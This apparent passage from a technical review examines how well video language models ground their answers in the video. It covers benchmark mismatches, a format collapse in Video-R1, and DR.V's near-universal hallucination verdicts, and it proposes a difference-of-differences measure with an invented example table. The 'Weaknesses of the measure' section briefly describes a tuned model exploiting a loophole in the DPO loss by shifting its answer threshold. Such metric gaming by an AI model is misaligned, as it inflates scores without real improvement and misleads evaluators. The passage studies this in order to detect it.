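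Some disagreement is reasonable, because ARGUS scores free descriptions, while ELV-Halluc tests whether a model assigns details to the right event. Settings also matter, and the ARGUS costs for EVA and Video-R1 don't match the default settings that Gong and colleagues state. According to their detailed results, EVA's cost at the default settings would be 48.80, the best of the five.

VideoHallucer scores can also drop sharply for reasons that seem unrelated to hallucination. With 16 frames, Video-R1 correctly answered 72.0% of the true questions and 68.5% of the false ones about objects and relations. With 64 frames, it correctly answered 4.5% and 5.0%. A model that gave clear yes/no answers would have to get almost every question wrong to score that low, so it is much more likely that Video-R1 stopped answering in a format that the scoring could parse.

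### Do benchmark scores predict dependence on the evidence?

Gong and colleagues checked whether systems with better benchmark scores also depended more on the correct window. They ran each of the three systems with 16, 32 and 64 frames and, for each of the nine configurations, measured the gap between correct and random windows on 400 questions. None of the five benchmark scores detectably predicted the gap. For VideoHallucer's pair score, the correlation was −0.17 (95% interval −0.75 to +0.60).

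Gong and colleagues claim only that they detected no relationship between the scores and the gap, which doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The nine gaps range from 11.5 to 17.8 points, each with a margin of error of about 5 points, so there was little real variation to predict. The VideoHallucer scores include Video-R1's collapse at 64 frames. For ARGUS, the comparison used word overlap with the reference caption instead of the hallucination cost.

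Comparing individual questions, with 2,522 for each system, gives more statistical power. EVA and VideoMind were right more often when they had found the evidence themselves, but the correct window was no more likely to change the outcome on those questions than on others. Whether a system found the evidence therefore helps predict whether its answer is right, but not whether the answer depends on that evidence.

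### Correct answers without visual support

A model can answer correctly by guessing, so Gong and colleagues also used DR.V, a tool that checks the claims in an answer against frames sampled from the video. In a test of 900 answers from DR.V's own benchmark, 42% to 65% of the correct answers, depending on the system, lacked sufficient visual support.

The exact percentages are uncertain because DR.V would count a claim as unsupported if the sampled frames don't show evidence for it, even if it is true of the video. The hallucination rates DR.V measured for the three systems differed by more than 20 points, so it can distinguish between systems on this benchmark, but this doesn't show that the rates themselves are accurate.

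Gong and colleagues ran DR.V on 4,884 answers about CG-Bench, and it reported hallucination in nearly all of them, whichever system and window they used. Replacing a random window with the correct one raised accuracy by about 17 points but barely changed DR.V's verdicts. Gong and colleagues suggest that DR.V almost always found something unsupported because the answers were long and contained many claims, while it checked only a few frames from a long video. Under these conditions, a preference-tuned model could improve considerably without any change in its DR.V score. Gong and colleagues advise first testing a metric on a change known to affect the model, such as supplying the correct window.

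### A difference of differences

The gap between a model's results with the right input and with a swapped one measures how much its answers depend on the recording. Testing whether preference tuning improved grounding requires comparing this gap before and after tuning.

Take a set of questions, each with a clip $v$ and its right answer $y$. For each question, choose a second clip $v'$ for which $y$ is wrong. Let $A(v)$ be the share of questions to which the model answers $y$ with the original clip, and $A(v')$ the share to which it still answers $y$ with the swapped clip. The swapped run keeps the original answer key, so a model that follows the video should have a low $A(v')$. The measure is

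$$G=\big[A_{\text{tuned}}(v)-A_{\text{tuned}}(v')\big]-\big[A_{\text{base}}(v)-A_{\text{base}}(v')\big]$$

A question counts as $1$ toward a model's gap if the model answers $y$ only for the original clip, $-1$ if it does so only for the swapped clip, and $0$ if it answers $y$ for both or neither. The gap is therefore the share of questions on which the answer changed in the right direction minus the share on which it changed in the wrong direction.

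Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about the order of steps in cooking videos, and all its clips show the usual order. The swapped clips show the same steps in the opposite order.

| Answers (invented) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ for the original clip only | 25 | 25 |
| $y$ for both clips | 35 | 45 |
| $y$ for the swapped clip only | 5 | 5 |
| $y$ for neither clip | 35 | 25 |
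| $A(v)$, the benchmark score | 60% | 70% |
| $A(v')$ | 40% | 50% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points |

The benchmark score rises by 10 points, but $G$ is zero. The tuned model names the usual order, whichever clip it gets, on ten more questions than before tuning. It has learned more about cooking or about patterns in the benchmark's questions, but its answers don't follow the video any better.

When a question has two possible answers, a model that doesn't answer $y$ for the swapped clip must be right about that clip. The gap then equals the accuracy on the original clips plus the accuracy on the swapped clips, each scored by its own key, minus 100%. For the fully trained model in *Taming Hallucinations*, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 95.8% on original clips and from 59.9% to 80.1% on edited ones, so the gap grew from 51.6 to 75.9 points and $G$ is roughly 24. The questions have more than two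 options, so this estimate assumes that every wrong answer was the right one for the other clip. The model also had a different kind of training, on data much like the test.

### Weaknesses of the measure

The most serious problem is that $G$ can rise when only the threshold for answering "yes" has changed. Lowering the log-odds of "yes" by the same amount for every clip can raise the gap from zero to 100 points, even though the model distinguishes the clips no better than before.

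The results for Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench's sound questions suggest that this matters in practice. Those questions aren't matched pairs, but one can calculate the same kind of gap from accuracy on the "yes" and "no" questions. In *OmniDPO*'s results, this gap grew from 35.2 to 55.0 points after tuning, while the separation $d'$ stayed at 1.9.

Answer probabilities help detect this. Let $\ell(v)$ be the log-odds of $y$ against the alternative answer given clip $v$. A model that exploits the loophole in the DPO loss shifts these log-odds by the same amount for both clips, so the difference $\ell(v)-\ell(v')$ doesn't change, as it should. But tuning can also make a model more confident about everything, which scales up all its log-odds and widens the difference even if the model doesn't recognize the content any better.

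One measure that avoids both problems is the number of questions for which $y$ has higher log-odds with the original clip than with the swapped one. Neither a shift in the threshold nor a uniform increase in confidence changes this count. If it rises after tuning, the model has become better at telling the clips apart, whereas a rise in $G$ alone may only mean that tuning moved the threshold. The count requires the model's probabilities, which are easy to get from open models but often unavailable from commercial ones.

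If the swapped clip is an unrelated video, a model can do well just by detecting that the question doesn't fit. An edited clip may contain artefacts that reveal the edit, so it is safer to generate or edit both clips in a pair. If the preference data already contained swaps, as in the audio-visual methods that replace soundtracks, the test should use a different kind of change. Otherwise $G$ may measure how well the model learned to recognise the swap.

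$G$ combines four accuracies, so it is noisier than an ordinary before-and-after gain. With 1,000 questions and accuracies near 50%, chance could produce a $G$ of about 6 points if the four accuracies were independent, compared with 4.4 for an ordinary gain. In both cases the real margin is probably smaller because the runs share the same questions. Researchers should also publish the four counts in the table above, because a $G$ of zero can result from gains and losses that cancel out.

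A first attempt would need no new videos. Poppi and colleagues have already trained base and tuned versions of three models, and each of their held-out examples with a fixed answer includes one clip that fits the answer and one that doesn't.
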